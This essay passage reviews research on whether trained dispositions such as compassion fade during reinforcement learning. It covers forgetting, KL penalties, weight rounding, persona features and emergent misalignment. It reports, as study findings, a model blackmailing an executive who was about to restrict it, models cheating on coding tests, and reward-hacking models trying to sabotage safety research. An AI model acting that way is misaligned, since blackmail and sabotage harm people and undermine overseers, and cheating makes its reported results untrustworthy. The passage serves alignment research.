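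A value-laden feature is more likely to fade than a factual one. The scheduling model may need to represent that a courier will be on the roof on Thursday, since this could affect the order of the work, but it doesn't need another feature marking the courier's fall as something to prevent. That feature would be active in the same episodes without helping to produce the right dates, and features like this lost the most in the toy networks. Whether it fades in a language model depends on whether it disturbs the schedule. If it affects only the part of the network that writes warnings, the reward creates no pressure to suppress it.

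The model may also have no separate feature of this kind. It may use one general feature for "this is going wrong" to represent a courier's fall, a crashed program and a double-booked crane. Coding and scheduling tasks would then keep that feature important, and how often post-training reuses pretrained features in this way would matter more than how much room a layer has.

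## The case that reinforcement learning changes too little to erase much

All four routes of fading require training to change the weights, and reinforcement learning may change them too little, or in the wrong directions, to erase much. For example, the Qwen model described in the previous section kept nearly all its common-sense accuracy after learning maths by reinforcement learning, while a copy trained by supervised fine-tuning lost more than half.

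### Reweighting what the model already does

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just produced. In the earlier example, the model gives a kind response 15% of the time, a plain response 35% and a failed one 50%. A simple on-policy method would collect many attempts, throw away the failures and train the model to imitate the rest. Those are 30% kind and 70% plain, so the model learns to stop failing without changing the balance between kind and plain responses.

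KL divergence measures how far this moves the model. If p is the old probability of each response and q the new one, the divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all responses. Here both successful responses double in probability, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that always succeeds. A model that always gives the plain response has a divergence of 1.05. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model much further because the example answers come from another source. If they all use an approach that the model originally chose once in a thousand attempts, a model that imitates them perfectly has a divergence of 6.9.

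In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that discarding a model's failed attempts gives the distribution closest to the original among those that succeed every time. They also prove that repeated on-policy training converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one, among those the network can represent. The second proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1, a family of policies with a mathematical form that neural networks generally lack, and rounds of training that each fit the filtered attempts almost exactly.

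Real training takes small steps and draws new attempts after each one. In the section on drift, this process reduced the kind response to about 7% of the successes. When 1% of responses still fail, that model's divergence from the original is 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the closest model with the same failure rate. A model can therefore stay fairly near its starting point and still lose most of a less common response.

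### Forgetting at the same accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, which they trained on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. For each task they trained many copies with different settings, some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and others by imitating example answers, which for maths and science came from stronger models. They then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks and compared the copies that best combined new and old performance. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved more of the old abilities. The same was true of a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

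Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely. To check whether this explained the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues tried an on-policy method that learned only from successes and an offline method that learned from both good and bad answers. The on-policy method behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and the offline one behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so whether the model trained on its own answers mattered more than whether it learned from failures.

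They then used a much smaller network to find out what predicts forgetting. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even number counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could succeed in many ways, such as answering 0 for every even digit or spreading its answers over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They trained it further on the digits with five methods, in about 500 runs each, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

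The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and final networks on the digits, averaged over the answers the original network would have given. This version of the divergence is large when the final network almost never gives an answer that the original often gave. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34 to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52 to 55%. Networks that changed a lot sometimes forgot less than networks that changed little.

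That is a problem for the simplest version of the case for persistence, in which dispositions survive because the weights barely move. It fits the inner-product rule better, because under that rule a small change can do a lot of damage if it points in the wrong direction. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the training steps with the largest KL changes also tended to point more directly towards errors on the clothing task. They have no explanation for why a larger change on the new task does more damage to old ones.

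Reinforcement learning also left the general layout of the language model's features mostly intact. The researchers compared how similarly each model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while an equally accurate model trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56. However, a measure this broad could miss the loss of a single feature, such as one that represents a person in danger.

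### On-policy data or the KL penalty?

In runs that use a KL penalty, the penalty might be what preserves old abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested it on the other two tasks as well as on competition maths and two sets of safety questions. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. In the supervised runs, the models learned to imitate correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

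| Model and training task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
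| Qwen, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler algorithm that doesn't compare attempts the way GRPO does learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on the model's own current outputs was the main protection against forgetting.

The outputs do have to come from a recent version of the model. Models forgot severely when the researchers trained them for two epochs on correct answers collected from the starting model, but forgot little or nothing when the researchers collected new answers at the start of each epoch. A likely reason is that training on a fixed set keeps pushing the model towards those exact answers, even after it has learned to solve the problems. With fresh answers, the average push vanishes once every answer is correct,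 because the model already produces those answers as often as they appear in the training data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated model whose outputs form two humps along a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. On-policy training moved the second hump to its target and left the first almost unchanged, while supervised training reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the target was further away, on-policy training began to damage the old hump too. When the model had only one hump that had to move to learn the new task, on-policy training did slightly more damage than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64).

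So it matters how separate a disposition is from the task. If a model has one way of writing code and another way of talking to people in trouble, training can change the first without changing the second. In the courier example, a warning comes in the same reply as the schedule, so it may be closer to the case with one hump.

The experiments also give weaker support to KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Across all of Chen and colleagues' models, tasks and methods, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so it explained about 27% of the variation. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after a KL change of 3.0, but only 11.9 after a change of 9.2. Reinforcement learning still had the smallest KL changes and the smallest losses, which partly replicates *RL's Razor*, but KL divergence did little to predict which kind of supervised training would cause more forgetting.

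These runs were short, at roughly 200 to 300 updates if each batch of the 10,000 to 13,000 examples gives one update over two epochs. The tests also mostly measured abilities rather than dispositions. The safety questions come closer to measuring a disposition, and so does a test of conversation. On that test, the Llama model's win rate was 41.6% before training, 41 to 43% after reinforcement learning and between 0 and 23.5% after supervised fine-tuning. But none of these tests measures whether a model shows concern for someone when its task doesn't call for it.

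### What a KL penalty leaves unguarded

A KL penalty can directly protect some dispositions. With the penalty, training maximises the average over training prompts x of

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

where r is the reward for response y, π is the current model, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best policy gives a response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r/β). Two responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so they keep their original proportions.

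The penalty is averaged only over prompts that come up in training, though, so it doesn't directly protect a disposition that those prompts never bring out.

The two-weight network from the section on interference illustrates the gap. Both weights start at 0.5, and training uses only the input (1, 0). Suppose weight decay reduces the second weight to zero while a penalty on changes in the output holds the first in place. The output for (1, 0) is still 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but the output for the old input (1, 1) has dropped from 1.0 to 0.5.

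A penalty can still help preserve an unexercised disposition indirectly, by limiting how far training moves the weights that the disposition shares with the task. How much it helps depends on how much the two overlap, as with any other interference.

Developers often leave out the KL penalty. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that even without it, each update stays close to the current model because clipping limits how much the update can change the probabilities. But this doesn't limit the total change over a whole run. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. If each step has a divergence of 0.000001, a thousand steps in random directions add up to about 0.001, but a thousand steps in the same direction add up to about 1. Each step is also measured from the current model, not the original, so nothing pulls a weakened disposition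 back toward its original strength.

On-policy training is also poor at restoring a response that has become very rare. A model that warns the courier in one of 100,000 attempts will almost never produce a warning for training to strengthen, even if the reward later favours warnings.

### Weights that seem not to move

Another argument for persistence is that reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, ignoring differences below the test's tolerance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

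The KL penalty made almost no difference here either. In one model, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The training data mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged.

Much of the apparent stability of the weights comes from rounding, though most dispositions would be hard to erase if most weights never changed. Models usually run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which uses only seven bits for the digits after the leading one. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.016 and 0.031), it has 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.00012 apart, and the computer rounds every weight in that range to the nearest value.

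*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The median weight is about 0.025, and with a learning rate of 0.000001, each step moves a weight by about 0.000001. To reach the next stored value, a weight has to cross half the gap between stored values, or 0.000061, which takes about 61 steps in the same direction. After four training steps, 98.8% of the model's weights still had their original values.

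However, standard software preserves the small updates by adding them to a 32-bit copy of every weight. It then rounds that copy to produce the weights that the model runs on. After about 61 steps in the same direction, the model's weight jumps to the next value. When the steps are in random directions, typical drift takes about 3,700 steps to get that far. Rounding therefore delays interference and drift but doesn't prevent them.

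Rounding can stop weight decay completely. A 32-bit weight can't register a change smaller than about one part in 34 million. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.01, each step should shrink an idle weight by one part in 100 million. That change is rounded away every time, so the weight stays the same however long training continues. With λ at 0.1, the change is one part in 10 million, which is large enough to register.

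Several experiments confirm that rounding explains much of the apparent stability. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that a fixed cut-off can miscount changes, because the gaps between bfloat16 values are wider for larger weights. With a test designed for the format, they found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of models. The figure fell sharply when they raised the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit weights instead and got the same performance, but every weight changed.

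Longer training also changes more of the stored weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model. Three versions trained on maths or code kept 46 to 54% of their weights unchanged, while two trained for much longer on mixed tasks kept 36 to 38% unchanged. The difference in tasks could explain part of the gap.

Developers who want faster learning may also remove some of the delay. Nazemi and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate made up for the updates that rounding hides. But at the same reward, the model had moved about 1.5 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as it did with a more precise 16-bit format. Rounding weights up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close they are to each stored value, gave the same speed with much less extra movement.

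Changing a small share of the weights can still have a large effect. In a model with 8 billion weights, 5% is 400 million. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread over almost every layer, in patterns that could alter a layer's output in nearly any direction. In their comparison, fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left most weights unchanged, yet Chen and colleagues found that this kind of data can cause severe forgetting. The two studies used different models and learning rates, but their results are another reason not to measure what a model has kept by counting its unchanged weights.

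### Where the updates go

Different runs tend to change the same weights, and rounding doesn't explain why. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in either of two runs, about 58% changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The runs mostly didn't change the weights that contribute to the strongest patterns in each layer, while supervised fine-tuning tended to change them. When the researchers scrambled the internal arrangement of some layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

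Some researchers conclude that the pretrained model's structure steers reinforcement learning towards changes that do little to disturb its main computations. If so, a disposition that relies on those computations should be fairly safe from erasure. Concern for others might rely on them, since people and their feelings come up throughout human text.

A disposition that the model rarely expresses might rely on weaker patterns, where the updates are concentrated. A direction can also look harmless only because training never tests what it affects. For example, if no training prompt involves danger, a weight that affects only warnings can look harmless. Zhu and colleagues did not look for particular dispositions, so their results don't show which of these cases is more common.

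### Forgetting in finished models

In controlled experiments, researchers train one model on one task, while developers usually combine several training stages and use far more data. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after such stages. They used 12 benchmarks with close to 100 parts, covering areas such as logic, culture and science.

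Instead of comparing average scores, they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. A model that forgets 15 answers out of 100 and learns 15 others has the same average but has still lost something. They also subtracted the losses that guessing would produce. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training and each question has k options, the expected share of lucky guesses that later turn into errors is

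(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

For a model that goes from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, this is 2%.

Forgetting was usually low or moderate (about 10 to 20% of all questions). Reasoning training on top of a pretrained model caused little forgetting overall, but more in general knowledge and a lot in culture. Models already trained to follow instructions forgot little after a small amount of reasoning training. With large amounts of data, the results varied widely, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that reliably explained them. Models trained on a broad mixture of subjects tended to forget less than models trained narrowly on code.

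The study doesn't show the clear advantage for reinforcement learning seen in the controlled experiments. Harmon and colleagues grouped reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning because the two had similar effects on forgetting in their data. But only a few of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, and the models also differed in their data and earlier training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method. One large model trained by reinforcement learning, Intellect-2, forgot almost nothing, but it had hardly improved at maths either. A smaller Qwen maths model, whose training also included reinforcement learning, forgot a good deal in many areas.

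Some of this forgetting was a change in how models answered. The Qwen maths model often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained on code sometimes gave a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. The models may still have known the answers. But for a disposition like concern for others, losing the response can matter as much as losing the knowledge behind it.

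## The case that dispositions survive by sharing machinery with skills in use

A disposition could survive long training even if the updates were large. Concern for others probably depends on features that represent what people want, believe and feel, and many ordinary tasks need those features too. If training weakened them, the reward would fall, and later updates would restore them.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to delete the old customer records because the site is slow. The agent has to work out that she wants a faster site, that she probably believes nobody needs the old records, and that she would be upset if the unpaid invoices disappeared with them. If the checker tests both the site's speed and whether the invoices still load, the reward favours a model that represents her aim, her mistaken belief and the outcome she would regret.

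One of the old records contains a message from a customer whose new heater has started to smoke. Telling the owner wouldn't affect the score, and in that sense the disposition to tell her is unexercised. But it uses the same kinds of features as the task: what the customer fears, what the owner doesn't know, and what may happen if nobody tells her. A run of sorting problems would protect the disposition much less, because the agent wouldn't have to work out anyone's intentions.

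### A character carried over from pretraining

The persona selection model (Marks et al., February 2026) suggests that dispositions and skills share even more machinery. On this view, post-training refines the Assistant, one of the personas learned in pretraining. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Kindness and coding skill would then both belong to one character, which the language model enacts in every task.

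Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect training to reuse characters. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals has much of what an agent needs. Post-training also consists almost entirely of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given the desired answer. Adjusting an existing character is therefore an easy way to raise the score, and they think deep learning tends to adapt mechanisms it already has. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses.

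The strictest version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Bayes' rule then multiplies each character's probability by the probability that the character would have given the answer in that example. Suppose a model gives equal odds to a kind programmer and an indifferent one, who write equally good sorting code. A thousand correct sorting programs are equally likely to come from either, so they leave the odds unchanged, and disuse alone wouldn't make the Assistant less kind.

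When occasions for kindness do come up, whether the disposition fades depends on how the model is trained. In the courier example, suppose the kind character warns 60% of the time and the indifferent one never does, which at even odds gives the original rate of 30%. If the model learns to imitate ten example answers that repair the schedule without a warning, each answer multiplies the odds of kindness by 0.4, and after all ten the odds have fallen to about 1:9,500. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts doesn't have this effect on average, because about 30% of the successful attempts still include a warning.

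Real training isn't exact Bayesian updating, and Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. For example, when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a recipe for anthrax outside any conversation, the model always changed the subject. A model that only predicted text would sometimes continue the recipe. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. One rival view is that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant. If so, a kind character might tell us little about what the system would do.

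### What researchers find inside models

Some evidence for reuse comes from features that survive post-training. Marks and colleagues describe features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that respond when people display these traits in ordinary text. When researchers amplified these features, the Assistant displayed the same traits. Another study they cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These few often concern refusals, false information or the format of a conversation.

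Researchers can also look for a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a whole character trait. They average the activity over responses that show the trait and over responses that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain description of the trait is enough to automate the process, and subtracting the vector from the model's activity suppresses the trait.

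Marks and colleagues report persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and training data can move a model along these vectors, as we would expect if training selects among existing characters. The vector for evil breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which activate on passages of those kinds in the pretraining text.

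Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much larger set of characters. They asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, to play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activity for each role and found the directions in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers. The Assistant was close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average over the other roles.

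To see whether this axis existed before post-training, they added it to the activity of two pretrained models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The models then described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. When describing themselves, the models more often used words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Professional help and kindness therefore seem to go together in the pretrained models, which supports the idea that training one could help preserve the other.

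Conversations about coding kept all three models near the Assistant end of the axis. A long run of coding tasks would therefore keep activating a character that pretrained models associate with kindness. However, this doesn't show that coding needs the character's kindness, and training could separate its competence from its kindness without lowering the reward.

Lu and colleagues also found that models moved away from the Assistant end when users revealed that they were emotionally vulnerable. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a Llama model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. These shifts happened without any change to the weights and depended mostly on the user's latest message. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Coding tasks may keep the character stable during coding but do little to stabilize it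 in the conversations where people most need compassion.

Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be the easiest to find, so researchers could overestimate how much post-training reuses. It is also unclear how much post-training can add. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much larger runs to give models more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona, and some critics expect heavy reinforcement learning to distort the personas themselves. But Marks and colleagues say the persona selection model didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

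### Rewarding some traits improves others

If traits share machinery, rewarding one should also change others that the reward doesn't measure. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that called for those traits. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the reply.

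In the clearest test, researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. A comparison model trained on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power. The model with the health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Fourteen of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. The model's score on impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

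The effect also worked in the other direction. When the researchers trained the model on several subjects but left out health and science, it still improved on health evaluations. This is good evidence that some traits are linked across subjects, because advice about medicines has little in common with a coding test except general habits such as honesty and care.

Some of the improvement could have come from greater caution. A model trained on several subjects refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions both models answered, the model trained on several subjects still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

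These results concern traits that training rewarded, so they don't show that an unrewarded trait would survive. Another of the experiments suggests that the reward was essential. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations from several subjects, which gave it occasions for good behaviour, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. We can't tell whether the traits faded in the helpfulness model, because the researchers compared it with another model that had been through reinforcement learning, not with its own starting point.

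The links may also be fairly weak in ordinary models. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between alignment evaluations was only 0.107, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. The main common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with about 15 to 21% expected by chance. So maintaining honesty in coding tasks might help preserve concern for others, but the two could also change largely independently.

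### Understanding people without caring about them

The main objection is that a task can maintain a model's understanding of feelings without maintaining its concern about them. To avoid deleting the invoices, the coding agent has to predict what would upset the shop owner, but a con artist has to predict that too. If an agent that cared about her and one that didn't would earn the same reward, training maintains the features that represent her feelings but doesn't select for the readout that turns them into concern.

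In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can represent the danger a user is in as well as the user's mood. They had the model write stories about characters who felt 171 different emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion from the model's activity on the stories. They then gave it a message from a cheerful user who had taken a painkiller and wanted more. When they raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the vector for "terrified" became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

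This model also seems to have a well-established link from someone's situation to a caring response. The researchers wrote eight user messages whose mood differed from the mood they expected in the reply. Activation of the "loving" vector rose just before the reply in every case, even when the user only complained about a dull sales report. If the same thing happens before every coding answer, training constantly activates part of the machinery for concern.

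Being active doesn't guarantee that a feature is maintained, though. In the toy networks that Masip and colleagues studied, the features that remained active without helping lost the most capacity. The "loving" vector may not even be active for much of a coding task, since a coding agent's output is mostly businesslike. In one reply to a confused user, the vector was active on the patient, caring parts and negative on most of the businesslike remainder.

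A blackmail experiment shows that a model can understand a person's distress and still exploit it. Sofroniew and colleagues had an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 manage email at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive who was about to restrict it was having an affair, and that he had begged a colleague to keep the affair private because exposure would destroy his marriage. Activation of the vector for "desperate" rose sharply as the model read this plea, so the model was representing his distress. It then used the affair to blackmail him.

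In a related scenario, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations as it planned how to use its leverage. So a change inside the model can weaken its restraint while leaving its understanding of people largely intact. But the researchers made this change by hand, so it doesn't show that long training would have the same effect. The final version of the model never committed blackmail in this scenario, apparently because it too often recognised that it was being tested.

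One reply to the objection is that the readout may also be shared. The coding agent has to predict that the owner would regret losing the invoices and keep them for that reason. If the model uses one general step from "someone would regret this" to "avoid it", training on the coding task maintains that step, which also helps the customer with the smoking heater.

Some findings on emotion features fit this reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model used nearly the same vectors for the emotions of the user, the Assistant and two people called Person 1 and Person 2. The vectors did differ between the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, and those for the other speaker also seemed to partly represent how the current speaker might react. That could be part of a link between noticing a feeling and responding to it.

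However, a model can have features that apply to everyone without having a readout that does. The reward depends on what the owner wants, so a model that acts like an employee who is attentive to the boss and indifferent to the customers would score just as well. If the model represents whose regret it is, training may maintain the readout that leads from the owner's regret to action and leave the one for other people's regret unused. The unused readout could then weaken through decay, or stop matching the features it reads as they change, as in the toy cases of readout misalignment.

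Sharing therefore protects a disposition well when the task rewards it almost directly, as it does trying to do what the user meant. How well sharing protects concern about third parties depends on how general the readout is. Sofroniew and colleagues studied one model at particular points in its development, so their results can't show whether that readout would survive a long run of coding tasks.

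### When sharing spreads damage

In the courier example, the log-odds of a warning start at −3 and the danger feature adds 2.15. Suppose 1.6 of this comes through a general readout for pointing out what someone would regret, and the other 0.55 through weights that serve only warnings about danger. If coding tasks maintain the general readout and decay removes the other 0.55, the warning rate falls from 30% to 20%. With no sharing, it would fall to 5%. Sharing also exposes a disposition to changes it would otherwise escape.

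If training rewards a very different habit and reverses the general readout from +1.6 to −1.6, the rate falls below 2%, even if the weights used only for danger stay intact. Doubling the readout instead would raise the rate to 68%. Sharing machinery therefore protects a disposition while the task rewards keeping that machinery as it was, but exposes the disposition to damage when the task rewards a harmful change.

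The best-known example of such damage is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although neither appeared in the code.

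The persona selection model explains this by treating training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model initially gives 94% probability to a competent, well-meaning Assistant, 5% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one, and that these characters would insert a security flaw without being asked 0.1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one such example, Bayes' rule gives the well-meaning character 6%, the careless one 63% and the malicious one 31%. After a second, the malicious character is the most likely, at 56%.

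If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters might supply it, so the example is little evidence of which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same code with such requests, a technique called inoculation prompting, no longer makes a model broadly misaligned. This result suggests that the damage depends on what the behaviour implies about the character, as well as on the code itself.

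Evidence from inside models supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, using a tool trained on the model's pretrained version. In the pretraining text, the feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

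Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four other models, and some further changes directly relevant to compassion. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. On unrelated open-ended questions, the copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass the model's restrictions became more active, while those for empathetic language, responding to a crisis and being an assistant became less active.

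So training a model on bad advice about one subject can suppress empathy, even when none of the examples reject empathy. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with values, but some of the value-related ones could control the behaviour. In one Gemma model, turning down a single feature reduced misaligned answers to nearly 1%. Amplifying safety-related features that the training had suppressed worked about as well, which suggests that the training had made these features less active without destroying them.

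Training on text about bad characters seems to do less harm than training the Assistant to give bad answers. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories of villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from them did. This fits the idea that the Assistant changes most when it gives the bad answers itself, although the language model's phrasing may also have mattered.

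The amount of sharing seems to affect how far the changes spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how narrow training changed a model's activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The changes overlapped moderately to strongly. They were more alike when the two kinds of prompt had activated more similar directions, at least at the last token of each prompt. The inner-product rule gives a reason to expect this, since updates spread more easily between texts that activate the same features.

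Neutral tasks shouldn't cause this kind of damage, and the copies trained on good advice suggest that narrow training is fairly harmless in itself. But giving good advice also exercises the helpful side of the Assistant, so those copies don't isolate the effect of disuse. A coding task can stop being neutral if its checker accepts cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models that already knew ways to cheat were trained with reinforcement learning in environments where cheating worked. The models began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research, at about the same point in training that they learned to cheat.

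Cheating could affect how a model treats people through the emotion vectors. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding tests that it couldn't pass honestly, it cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector suppressed and about 70% of the time with it amplified. The same vector also increased blackmail. If a checker rewarded the cheating, reinforcement learning might also strengthen the vector's influence, and the model could become more willing to exploit people even if its coding tasks didn't involve any.

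## Does disuse alone remove a learned ability?

An ability could fade just because training doesn't use it, or only when something else replaces it. For a disposition like concern for others, it is hard to tell which is happening, because nobody can trace all the weights it uses or all the training text that affects them. Researchers have had more success telling the two apart in small networks that can solve one task in two ways, and in language models with a behaviour tied to a trigger that is absent from later training.

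### An ability that fades while training succeeds

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt gives made-up names for a few objects and then shows one of them again, the model can find the matching example and copy its name. In-weights learning means recalling an answer stored in the weights during training. It works without examples in the prompt, but not for objects the model has never seen.

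Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could solve the task by copying their label. It could also solve it by memorising the label for each of the 1,600 classes, since these labels stayed the same throughout training.

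To test for in-context learning, the researchers relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless. The networks learned to use the labels given in the prompt, then gradually lost this ability while their training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, but these runs lasted up to 50 million steps. The ability faded at every network depth they tried, though more slowly with more classes or a wider network.

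This is close to the courier example, where occasions come up but the response has no consequence. The prompts always contained a matching character, so copying could have solved the task throughout, but it made less difference as the network memorised more labels. However, a competing strategy was growing at the same time, and that could have caused the fading instead of disuse.

### Regularisation tests

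Singh and colleagues penalised large weights in different parts of the network. A transformer's attention layers let each position in the text use information from earlier positions, which copying requires. Its MLP layers process each position separately and seem to hold much of what the network has memorised.

| Where the penalty applied | What happened to in-context learning |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Faded |
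| All weights, moderate strength | Lasted to the end of the run |
| All weights, very strong | Faded again |
| MLP layers only | Faded much less |
| Image-reading layers only | Faded much less |
| Attention layers only | Faded |

The first row shows that this kind of fading doesn't need weight decay. In the second, the weight penalty preserved the model's ability to copy, even though the researchers added the penalty to the loss and trained with Adam, a combination that shrinks idle weights especially fast. Copying survived because the model still used it for the task, and copying apparently needed smaller weights than memorising 1,600 labels. Memorisation faded a little instead.

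Penalising only the MLP layers had a similar effect, probably because it discouraged memorisation without weakening the copying. With a very strong penalty, the network did badly at both strategies, so fading probably returned because the penalty left too little weight for either.

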